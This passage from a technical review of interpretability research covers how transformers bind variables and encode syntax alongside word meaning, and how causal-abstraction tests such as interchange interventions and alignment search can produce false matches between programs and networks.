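| A small network in place of the dot product | about 90% |
| No attention at all | 100% |

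The last network is a plain MLP that receives the whole prompt as one long vector. It reached 100% in all five runs, and its flip rate fell in the same way as the transformer's when words had fixed roles. It took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

A network without any attention heads can learn to represent a rule independently of the words and to use that representation. This counts against the claim that attention is the source of symbolic behaviour. In a transformer, such mechanisms involve heads because only heads move information between positions, but this does not show that the heads make the mechanism symbolic.

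Attention could still matter for longer texts, however. The plain MLP sees five tokens in fixed positions, so it never has to find a word at an unknown position. The intervention is also less specific in the MLP. This network has no separate vector for the third word, so the researchers added the difference to its entire internal state. How the MLP solves the task remains unknown. The small transformers developed no retrieval heads, so the experiments also don't show whether a network could learn to follow pointers without attention. Li and Webb suspect that the later two types of head need a greater variety of rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, in order to develop.

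Li and Webb found a similar pattern for binding. Their network reads a sequence such as *Alice friendly Bob tall Bob* and should answer *tall*, though the training data used arbitrary tokens instead of English words. They exchanged the markers for "first pair" and "second pair" at the final word and measured the flip rate, the share of prompts on which this made the model name the other attribute. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when each word had served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training and the test reversed these roles. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies. A plain MLP again reached 100%. Most names in ordinary language never serve as attributes, so the condition with fixed roles is closer to real text than the condition that gave 100%.

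### Learning to follow variables in a program

In a computer program, variables are explicit, and one variable can take its value from another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs of 17 lines. A short version with four lines is

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | k = 3 |
| 2 | b = 8 |
| 3 | q = b |
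| 4 | value of q? |

The answer is 8. In the real programs, the chain from the queried variable to its number had up to four steps, and other chains served as distractions.

Wu and colleagues identified three phases of training:

1. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The model mostly answered with the number on the first line, or with the number on the second line if there was one. In the short program, this shortcut could give 3. It worked surprisingly often because long chains tend to start near the top of a program.
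3. Much later, accuracy rose again and eventually exceeded 99.9%, wherever the answer stood and however long the chain was.

To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run, one position and layer at a time. In the short program, information about the value 8 moves from line 2 to the *b* in line 3, and then to the *q* in the question. Different layers handle successive steps, as in the tree-search model, but here the value moves forwards from its source to the question. A position cannot attend to later text, so the model has to pass values along before it reaches the question and the variable named there. In the box task, by contrast, Tang and colleagues found that models do most of the computation only when they reach the question.

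The fourth head in the ninth layer takes part in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the model represents variables similarly at each step. The account is incomplete for the longest chains, because in four-step programs the patching signal disappeared partway through the chain.

The model also keeps numbers and variable names in separate parts of its vectors. Swapping only the number part between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name part had the predicted effect in 87%. This is good evidence that the two are separable. The study does not test new fillers, because every program uses the same 26 letters and ten digits.

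The shortcut never went away entirely. When the answer is on the first line of a program, the trained model still sends that number to the last position after the first layers, as it did in the second phase. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. A model with almost perfect accuracy can therefore combine a rule over variables with a shortcut based on position.

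### Position, content and longer inputs

The difference between position and content matters more as inputs get longer. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) call a head positional if its attention stays on the same places when the tokens change places, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens. This is a weaker sense of "symbolic" than rules over variables require. A head that always attends to the word *cats* would count as symbolic, even though it depends on a particular word.

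They trained transformers with 12 layers of one head each on two tasks with the same structure:

- In the number task, a number specifies how many places to go back. In *t m c 3 1*, the last token leads one place back to *3*, which leads three places back to *t*, the answer.
- In the letter task, the second letter of a pair specifies the first letter of the next pair. In *C2 F7 DC GD*, the last pair leads to *DC*, which leads to *C2*, the answer.

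The number task required both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task required only symbolic ones. In both tasks, the models reached their highest accuracy only once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The models learned the number task gradually, solving one-step problems first and longer ones later, as more positional heads developed. Letter problems of every length needed a symbolic head in the last layer, so the models learned them all at nearly the same time.

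Urrutia and colleagues explain mathematically why the two kinds of head should differ on longer inputs. Their models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which turn each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. A head can then tell two tokens apart by the angle between their vectors. Let n be the length of the input, θ the angle per position, and ω = 2π divided by the number of letters. For simple one-head solutions to a single step of each task, the difference between the best and second-best match score is at most

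number task: the smaller of 1 − cos θ and 2π²/n²

letter task: 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

If this difference is close to zero, the head cannot pick out the right token. With eight letters and angles taken from the trained models (0.8 for the number task and 0.0027 for the letter task), the limits are as follows:

| Length of input | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |

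A positional head has to fit every position around the same circle, so neighbouring positions move closer together as the input grows. Symbolic heads avoid this crowding because they only have to separate the letters, whose number stays the same. Models have a similar crowding problem with positions in long lists of entities.

Urrutia and colleagues tested the trained models on inputs lengthened with tokens irrelevant to the answer. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% up to a length of 850, 53 times the training length. On the number task, the model barely coped with longer inputs. The mathematics predicts the direction of this difference better than its size. With the values above, the limit for the letter task reaches zero at about 290 tokens, but the trained model still worked at much greater lengths.

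The same contrast appeared in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on one-step versions of the tasks, with written reasoning switched off. At a length of 32, all three models scored below 50% on the number task and above 88% on the letter task. At a length of 100, they scored below 10% on the number task and above 65% on the letter task. These tests measured only the answers, so they cannot show that the angles between queries and keys caused the gap. Counting back dozens of places in a single pass may be hard for other reasons.

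## Do the vectors keep word meaning while carrying structure?

Many of the heads described so far add structural information to a vector that already represents a word. The vector still has to represent that word afterward, because otherwise a head that follows a pointer to *cats* would have nothing to copy to the output. Later layers may also need information about the word's meaning, such as that cats are more like dogs than like bells.

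### Similar words, similar vectors

Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A mechanism preserves these relations if *cats* and *dogs* still lie closer together than *cats* and *bells* after the model has marked each word with its role. This is a stronger requirement than keeping word identity. A model that replaced every word with an arbitrary code number could still tell the words apart, but it would lose the information that cats resemble dogs.

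Suppose *cats* is [3, 1], *dogs* is [3, 2] and *bells* is [−1, 4]. The distance from *cats* to *dogs* is 1, and from *cats* to *bells* it is 5. If a layer adds the same "subject" vector to each word, these distances stay the same, because the added vector cancels when you subtract one word's vector from another's. The residual stream works by addition, so a model can add structure without disturbing meaning.

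But adding to a vector does not guarantee that the word's meaning survives, so this has to be tested. What a layer adds can depend on the word. A layer that added [−4, 3] at *cats* and nothing elsewhere would make *cats* identical to *bells*. Similarity between whole vectors can be misleading. McCoy and colleagues note that language models sometimes have a few "rogue dimensions", whose values are so large that they dominate the usual measures of similarity but hardly affect the model's behaviour.

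### The structural probe

An early sign that structure might occupy only part of a vector came from the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes it as a search for a linear map under which the distances between word vectors match distances in the parse tree. If h(i) is the vector at word i, the predicted distance is

d(i, j) = |B (h(i) − h(j))|²

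Training adjusts the matrix B until d(i, j) is close to the number of edges between the two words. In *the bird builds ugly nests*, the target is 1 for *bird* and *builds*, 2 for *bird* and *nests*, and 4 for *the* and *ugly*. B can filter out directions in which words differ for other reasons, such as meaning.

Researchers turn the distances into a tree with Prim's algorithm, which starts with one word and repeatedly adds the word closest to any word already in the tree (*Derivational Probing*, 2025). A second version of the probe uses the length of a vector to represent a word's depth in the tree (*Schrödinger's Tree*, 2021).

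*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the distances are designed to show whether two words are related, but not the type or direction of the relation. In both *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats*, each noun is one edge from the verb, so even a perfect set of distances would not show who chases whom.

The probe might also use meaning, for instance by learning that birds often build nests. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on heuristics and statistics. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tries to separate the two with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which follow English grammar but contain invented words. With a similar aim, Zhao and colleagues trained models on grammatical nonsense, and a linear probe still recovered much of the tree from those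 models.

### A formula for fillers and roles

A probe extracts one property from a vector and ignores the rest. McCoy and colleagues instead tried to reconstruct the whole vector from a list of fillers and roles. They used tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in the 1980s as a way for a neural network to encode symbolic structure:

v = W (Σ f ⊗ r) + b

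The sum runs over all pairs of a filler vector f and a role vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r and arranges the results in a matrix.

Take the subject and object of *cats chase dogs*, leaving out the verb. *Cats* and *dogs* are again [3, 1] and [3, 2], the subject role is [1, 1], and the object role is [1, −1]. In this table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix:

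| | *Cats chase dogs* | *Dogs chase cats* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject noun ⊗ subject role | [3, 3; 1, 1] | [3, 3; 2, 2] |
| Object noun ⊗ object role | [3, −3; 2, −2] | [3, −3; 1, −1] |
| Sum | [6, 0; 3, −1] | [6, 0; 3, 1] |

Adding the two nouns without roles would give [6, 3] for both sentences. The tensor products give a different sum for each sentence, and a step called unbinding can recover each noun from it. For the subject of the first sentence, unbinding multiplies each row of [6, 0; 3, −1] by the subject role and adds the products, which gives 6 + 0 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives [3, 1], which is *cats*. Doing the same with the object role gives [3, 2], which is *dogs*.

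This simple version works because the two role vectors are at right angles. Exact unbinding is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain quite accurate even when the role vectors are not linearly independent.

W and b turn the matrix into a vector of the right size. They also allow for a network storing the same structure in a stretched, rotated or shifted form, in which no individual number has an obvious meaning.

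The tensor product preserves relations between words in the same role. In this example, *cats* and *dogs* are 1.4 apart as subjects, and *cats* and *bells* are 7.1 apart, so the ratio is still one to five. However, W can distort these distances. When role vectors are at right angles, *cats* as subject and *cats* as object have a dot product of zero, so their shared meaning is detectable only after unbinding.

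Binding IDs use a simpler, additive form, where the vector at a word is its content plus a marker. This works when each word has its own vector, but if several words share one vector, the sum doesn't determine which marker belongs to which word.

### Replacing a network's own vectors

In their DISCOVER method, McCoy and colleagues train the formula's filler vectors, role vectors, W and b to match an existing network's vectors as closely as possible. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right answer.

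They began with small networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The best-fitting role was a letter's place counted from both ends of the list. With these roles, the networks averaged at least 97% accuracy for every combination of task and architecture. The formula failed when all letters had the same role, because these tasks depend on order. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, a single shared role worked reasonably well.

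Two results suggest that this formula is not flexible enough to fit almost anything. Roles counted only from the left fit poorly for a network that reverses lists. Roles based on a letter's neighbours also did worse than roles based on its position from both ends, although there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 position roles.

The researchers studied the vector at a sentence's final full stop in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. This is the earliest position where the vector can include information from the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For sentences such as *the spy helped the poet*, the decoder made no errors with either the models' own vectors or the formula's vectors.

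That test shows what the vectors contain but not whether the language model uses it, because the decoder is a different network. For a stronger test, McCoy and colleagues turned to GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, and six tasks. These are simplified examples:

| Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
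| Running code | Reverse the list S, M, V | V, M, S |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| Question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

The researchers kept the original vectors for the instructions and worked examples in the prompt, and replaced those for the rest of the input with the formula's vectors in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then had to answer using the replacements. With the best roles, its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, and the largest drop was in arithmetic.

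These roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter of list x". The formulas also put all the earlier words in each vector, along with its own word. In *the spy helped the poet*, the vector at *helped* would hold *spy* in a role that combines the places of the two words, "subject noun" and "verb". Formulas that put only one word in each vector did worse, so the vectors evidently combine information about several words.

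### Moving an adjective

If the vectors are sums of filler–role pairs, an experimenter should be able to subtract one pair and add another. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS. On average, the model gave the answer for the edited input 90.3% of the time.

The simplest edits change a filler. Replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 97.8% of the time.

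Changing a role is a more interesting test. In one example, GPT-OSS has to put *the economists stopped the polite tourists* into the present tense. To move *polite* from the object to the subject, the experimenters change a vector v as follows:

v_new = v − W (f_polite ⊗ r_object-adjective) + W (f_polite ⊗ r_subject-adjective)

The constant b is the same before and after the edit, so it cancels. For example, let *polite* be [1, 2], the object-adjective role [1, −1] and the subject-adjective role [1, 1]. The edit subtracts [1, −1; 2, −2] and adds [1, 1; 2, 2], a net change of [0, 2; 0, 4] before W is applied. Unbinding with the new role then gives [1, 2], so only the word's role has changed. In GPT-OSS, the experimenters have to repeat this at every layer and at every token whose vector should contain *polite*, using the appropriate role for each token.

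The model should now answer *the polite economists stop the tourists*, although the input tokens have not changed. The success rates for five kinds of role edit were as follows:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
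| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

These edits might only change a word's place in the word order, with no effect on anything grammatical. To test this, the researchers compared two sentences in which *popular* moves from fifth to eighth word:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *the dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*.
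- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* becomes *the dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*.

In the first sentence, the adjective moves from a phrase that belongs to the subject to the object itself. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase that belongs to the object. If the edits changed only word order, the vector for one sentence should work equally well in the other. In the present-tense task, each edit worked essentially every time in its own sentence and never in the other. The edits were less specific for relative clauses, where the edit for the other sentence worked up to 61% of the time. The edits do depend on sentence structure, and this is some of the best evidence that an experimenter can change a word's grammatical role while keeping the word.

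### New pairs of filler and role

A formula of this kind could still fit a model that has learned unrelated vectors for *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*. With enough dimensions, the filler and role vectors can act as mere labels for the pairs, and W can assign each pair an arbitrary vector.

McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula without certain word-role pairs. For example, the fitting data might include *scientist* in other roles but never as the subject, and the formula would then have to produce the vector for a sentence in which the scientist is the subject. It can succeed only if the network combines words and roles in a regular way. The baseline assumes that the formula gets all the familiar pairs right and arranges the rest at random. With three withheld pairs, there are six possible arrangements, so the baseline success rate is one in six.

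The formula clearly beat this baseline in almost all networks, including the seven language models, but it often needed a penalty that discouraged using many dimensions. In preliminary tests on three language models with five withheld pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. In the preliminary tests of arithmetic in GPT-OSS, however, accuracy with two withheld pairs reached only 43% even with the penalty, below the 50% expected from guessing.

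The withheld pairs were not used to fit the formula, but the network's own training data had included the words in all positions. The experiment therefore shows that familiar combinations have a regular format, but not that a model can handle new ones. Other research suggests that networks often fail on new combinations. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, cited by McCoy and colleagues, networks trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. A network may develop regular vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

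### Where the formula fits less well

Word order describes the vectors at the full stop better than syntax does. For sentences with varied structures, roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence approximated the vectors much better than roles based on the parse. This remained true when McCoy and colleagues trained the decoder to output a parse instead of the sentence. For the vectors of GPT-OSS as it worked on the grammar tasks, syntactic roles gave a better approximation than word-order roles, but not by much.

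Surprisingly, the decoder reconstructed 96% of these sentences from the formula's approximations of the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but only 71% from the vectors themselves. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors follow the pattern of fillers and roles imperfectly, and that the formula removes the noise.

When the experimenters edited only the target word's vector in GPT-OSS, changing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well. Information about which word occurs is therefore mostly in that word's own vector, while information about its place in the sentence is spread over many tokens.

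DISCOVER tests roles that an analyst supplies, and a good fit does not show that the network uses exactly those roles. For example, if a network only counts positions from the left, a formula that counts from both ends will also fit, because the count from the right can go unused. The researchers' task-specific roles for GPT-OSS may likewise contain distinctions that the model does not make.

These experiments also leave open whether the vectors preserve how words relate in meaning. They test whether the right words come out in the right places, which requires only that the vectors identify each word. The formula learns a separate filler vector for every word and would work just as well if the vectors for *doctor* and *lawyer* were no more alike than those for *doctor* and *pepper*.

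### Removing syntax and removing meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied similarity directly, though between sentences rather than words. Their main model was the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as *the weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *a clever fox hid behind a bush*. They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase, such as *we must carefully observe the rules* with *the rules must be followed with care*.

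For each sentence, they computed two averages. The syntax average comes from other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, so that differences in meaning roughly cancel. The meaning average comes from translations of the sentence into six languages, so that differences in grammar and wording roughly cancel. They then removed the part of the sentence's vector x that lies along an average c:

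x_new = x − (x · c / |c|²) c

A similarity score compares two sets of sentences, such as the originals and their paraphrases, by measuring whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have partners that are close neighbours in the other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

Sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 in every layer when the vectors of their last tokens were kept in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. Removing the meaning average largely preserved the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, as did removing the average of an unrelated sentence. But removing the syntax average clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that grammar can be separated from meaning more easily than meaning can from grammar, since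 who did what to whom is part of what a sentence means.

Two further tests give a different picture. In one, a linear classifier had to identify the sequence of parts of speech. In the other, the correct paraphrase had to be among the three closest to the original. The table gives the best result from any layer:

| What they removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
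| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| Another sentence's meaning average | 85% | 83% |
| The syntax average | 10% | 90% |
| Another sentence's syntax average | 81% | 85% |

Here, removing syntax made the paraphrase slightly easier to find. The two measures differ because one compares a sentence's whole neighbourhood, while the other only tests whether the right paraphrase is close. The choice of measure therefore partly determines whether meaning appears to depend on grammar in these vectors. By both measures, removing the meaning average does little damage to grammatical information.

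The separation is also incomplete. Even in the middle layers, the two averages together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence's vector, and two-thirds of the paraphrases were still in the top three after the researchers removed the meaning average. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of parts of speech only approximates syntax. *She cut the rope with a knife* and *she knew the man with a beard* have the same sequence, but *with a knife* modifies the verb and *with a beard* modifies the noun. In the samples they checked, though, each sequence mostly corresponded to a single structure. They did not test how removing either average changes the text the model produces.

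### Agreement with unfamiliar words

When the same vector carries both meaning and structure, meaning may influence a computation that should depend only on structure. Subject-verb agreement is a good place to look for this, because a rule for agreement should treat an invented noun like any other, so that *the blicks near the door* is followed by *are*.

*The Grammar of Transformers* gives some reasons for doubt. It summarises earlier reviews, which found that models are sensitive to the particular words in a sentence, rely on surface heuristics and have difficulty with rare constructions. Results on the BLiMP benchmark also depend on how much a phenomenon involves meaning. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for quantifiers, negative polarity items such as *any*, and several other phenomena in which grammar and meaning interact.

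High scores on agreement between ordinary words are only weak evidence that a model can handle invented ones. Models usually split an unfamiliar word into several tokens, so its grammatical number may not be available at a single position. In their GPT-OSS experiments, McCoy and colleagues used only single-token words, so the success of their formula does not show whether models can handle invented words either.

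### When beliefs interfere with a syllogism

There is more direct evidence of interference in logic. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium completes the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, and the main competitor is B. They found four steps:

1. Some heads find the earlier *A are* and copy what followed it, which favours the wrong answer, B.
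2. At the second B, induction heads register that B has occurred before.
3. At C, a head in layer 11 attends to the second B and writes a vector that lowers B's logit.
4. Later heads carry this information and C itself to the last position, where C overtakes B.

The circuit finds the right letter by ruling out the repeated one, much like the circuit that completes a sentence about Mary and John by suppressing the repeated name. It does not need to represent that the As are Cs. Kim and colleagues describe it as error correction, unlike the rules of inference a human expert would apply.

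With letters, the circuit was necessary and sufficient for the model's preference for C. Removing its heads destroyed the preference, and keeping only those heads restored it. The same was true with numbers instead of letters, and with *each … is* instead of *all … are*.

Kim and colleagues then tested the circuit on real words. When the premises were true, as in *all men are humans* and *all humans are mortal*, the circuit was still necessary and by itself recovered most of the model's performance. When a premise was false, as in *all pilots are people* and *all people are blond*, the circuit was necessary but no longer sufficient. The model evidently also needed other heads, which the researchers link to its knowledge of the world.

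To check whether particular words affect the choice, they changed only the subject. Replacing A with another letter should not matter, because the choice is between B and C. With letters, the average change in the logit difference between B and C was 0.00. With real words, replacing the subject reduced the advantage of the right answer by 0.66 on average, though the effect varied greatly between prompts (standard deviation 1.27).

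The effect of real words also varied between models. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer to the repeated term:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Llama and Qwen did worse when the premises were false, as expected if knowledge from training interferes. Pythia did badly with real words in general, and worse with true premises than with false ones, so a conflict with that knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Associations between particular words could also disturb the circuit, whether or not the premises are true.

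## How can one tell whether a symbolic description fits the model?

A simple rule describes how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms with letters but fits less well when the syllogisms use real words. To compare a rule with a network more precisely, many researchers use the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a program is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The program describes a network correctly if changing a variable in the program has the same effect on the output as changing the part of the network that supposedly holds that variable.

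### Swapping one variable

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use two-digit addition as a test case. A program could add 27 and 64 as people do on paper. The last digits add up to 11, so it writes 1 and sets a variable called "carry" to 1. The first digits and the carry add up to 9, so the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If someone runs the program on 27 + 64 but sets the carry to 0, it outputs 81.

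To test whether a language model works this way, an experimenter runs it on 18 + 11, saves the activation that supposedly holds the carry, and inserts it into a run on 27 + 64. If the model answers 81, which is wrong for both sums, the result supports the program. An answer of 91 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 29 would mean that the activation held the whole answer.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the program's output:

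interchange accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps

Here is an invented example with four swaps:

| Original sum | Sum that supplies the carry | Program's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 81 | 81 |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 39 | 39 |
| 35 + 12 | 48 + 26 | 57 | 47 |
| 27 + 64 | 48 + 26 | 91 | 91 |

The interchange accuracy is 75%, but the last row is weak evidence. Both sums have a carry of 1, so a swap that did nothing would also produce 91. If the two sums have the same carry in half of a test's pairs, swapping an irrelevant activation will score 50%.

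*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs also do not establish where the network represents a variable. A stricter version of the theory therefore assigns each variable to a separate, non-overlapping part of the network.

### Learning where a variable is

Finding the part of a network that holds a variable can be easy if the network was built by hand. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such a network, which compares two pairs of items and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), where x1 and x2 are the items of the first pair. These neurons have equal values only if the items are the same, so together they hold the variable "the first pair matches".

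In a network trained on this task, researchers found no group of neurons that played this role. But they found the variable after rotating the space of activations, which means it lay along directions that mix many neurons.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure, which in outline works as follows:

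1. The researcher writes a program, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many coordinates the variable may occupy.
2. The method rotates the layer's vectors for two inputs, copies those coordinates from one vector into the other, and rotates the result back.
3. The network finishes its computation from the changed vector.
4. The method compares the output with what the program gives after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
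5. After many rounds, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

Boguraev and colleagues used the one-coordinate version in their filler-gap experiments. Unlike ordinary patching, the method trains a map to produce the result the researcher hopes to find, so a high score could reflect what the map has learned about the task.

### Matching any program to any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map between program and network to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the map, every program that solves a task matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

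- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the program's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are easy for a large language model to meet. A transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if one ignores numerical rounding.

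The proof works because an unrestricted map can perform the program's computation itself. Every activation identifies its input, so the map can look up the value each variable should have for that input. After a swap, it can look up the program's new output and return an activation that makes the network produce it. The network needs no carry variable because the map contains the equivalent of a complete table of sums.

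Geiger and colleagues give a smaller example of a map that supplies a missing variable. Suppose a system records whether the first pair of items matches and what the final answer is, but does not separately record whether the second pair matches. The first two facts determine the third, so a suitable map can make the system look as if it checks both pairs and then compares the results.

The theorem guarantees only that a matching map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network, first on the task with two pairs. Interchange accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would suggest that the variables are harder to find there. With the more flexible map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

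They then tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences about two people. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the names follow the order ABBA, and the answer is A, Juana. The program has one variable, which records whether the order is ABBA or ABAB. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible map matched the program perfectly to models of every size before any training. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around step 3,000, the map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage of training.

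The exception was a program that copies the first item into a variable and then computes the answer directly. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50% with all the maps. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too small for it. Even so, the results with random weights show that high interchange accuracy alone is not evidence that a network has learned the program.

### Restricting the map

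One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which cannot store a table of answers. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose during training much as the model's did. Sutter and colleagues found this intuitively convincing but could not justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Allowing only linear maps could also miss real variables, since some networks encode information nonlinearly. For example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle.

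*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can produce false matches too. It considers an absurd rule of grammar, by which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one: *the man is*, *the woman are*. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is −2 for *man* and 2 for *woman*, and the rest of the network ignores it. The second controls the verb, with *is* for negative values and *are* for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so the vectors are

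man = [−2, −1], woman = [2, −1]

If we replace the part of *man* along the direction halfway between the two coordinates with the corresponding part of *woman*, the result is [0, 1], and the network continues with *are*. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the network never uses gender for this purpose. The swap changes the verb here because the two genders are far apart on the first coordinate. If their values were −0.5 and 0.5, the second coordinate would rise only to −0.5 and the verb would stay singular. A linear map that can also stretch the coordinates overcomes this limit.

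Sutter and colleagues found such a false match in Pythia 1B. Their map rotated the vectors and then applied a linear transformation to only two coordinates. With the same kind of map, they could also swap the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed. But removing the two coordinates only lowered addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random ones, so the model evidently does not need them to add. They could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, so the link to the tens digit was probably arbitrary.

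Another warning sign is that the direction separating the inputs is at right angles to the direction that changes the output, as it was in both false matches. In real subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up. The researchers found the false matches with the slightly more flexible map, but they also proved that pure rotations can produce them under stricter conditions.

This objection applies most directly to results that depend on a learned map. Feng and Steinhardt estimated binding vectors by averaging, and Yang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole heads. Neither method used a search that could have constructed the match between the symbolic description and the model.

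### New words and new failures

Testing on new words is a simple way to expose some false matches, because a map that works like a table of answers fails on inputs missing from the table. In another experiment on sentences about two people, Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another. Interchange accuracy was low, so the map had learned about particular names. Rotations need this test too, because Kumon and Yanaka found that the directions learned by alignment search can transfer poorly to new vocabulary. McCoy and colleagues tested for the same kind of overfitting by withholding some word-role pairs.

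Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the theorem, accepting that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every program that some map can match to it. An experimenter can still use such a map to control the network, but a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in untested situations. For example, suppose we describe how a child compares pairs of shapes and faces with a program that checks each pair and then compares the results. The child should then also succeed with arrows. If the child fails, the program was too general a description.

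Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether language models would handle new versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, which should not become harder when the currency changes to Turkish lira.

Predicting errors is an even stronger test, because many programs that solve a task will give the same right answers. Tang and colleagues, for example, used the "removed" tag to predict errors.

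### Do individual heads fit their labels?

Many descriptions of circuits also give each head a role, such as "finds the right object and copies it". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested how reliable such labels are. They had used the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to build an automated researcher that designed experiments on known circuits and described what each head does. Its descriptions sometimes differed from the published ones, so the team re-examined the heads.

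One of the circuits was the one that Prakash and colleagues had found for the box task in Llama-7B. Its largest group, Group A, has 40 heads that supposedly attend to the right object and pass the word to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 texts in three ways:

1. They measured how often the head attended most to the right object.
2. They converted the head's output into scores for tokens, and counted how often a wrong object from the text came first.
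3. They replaced the head's value with one from another text, and counted how often this raised the probability of the right object by at least 1%. For a helpful head, this should be rare.

The results for four of the heads show how much they differ:

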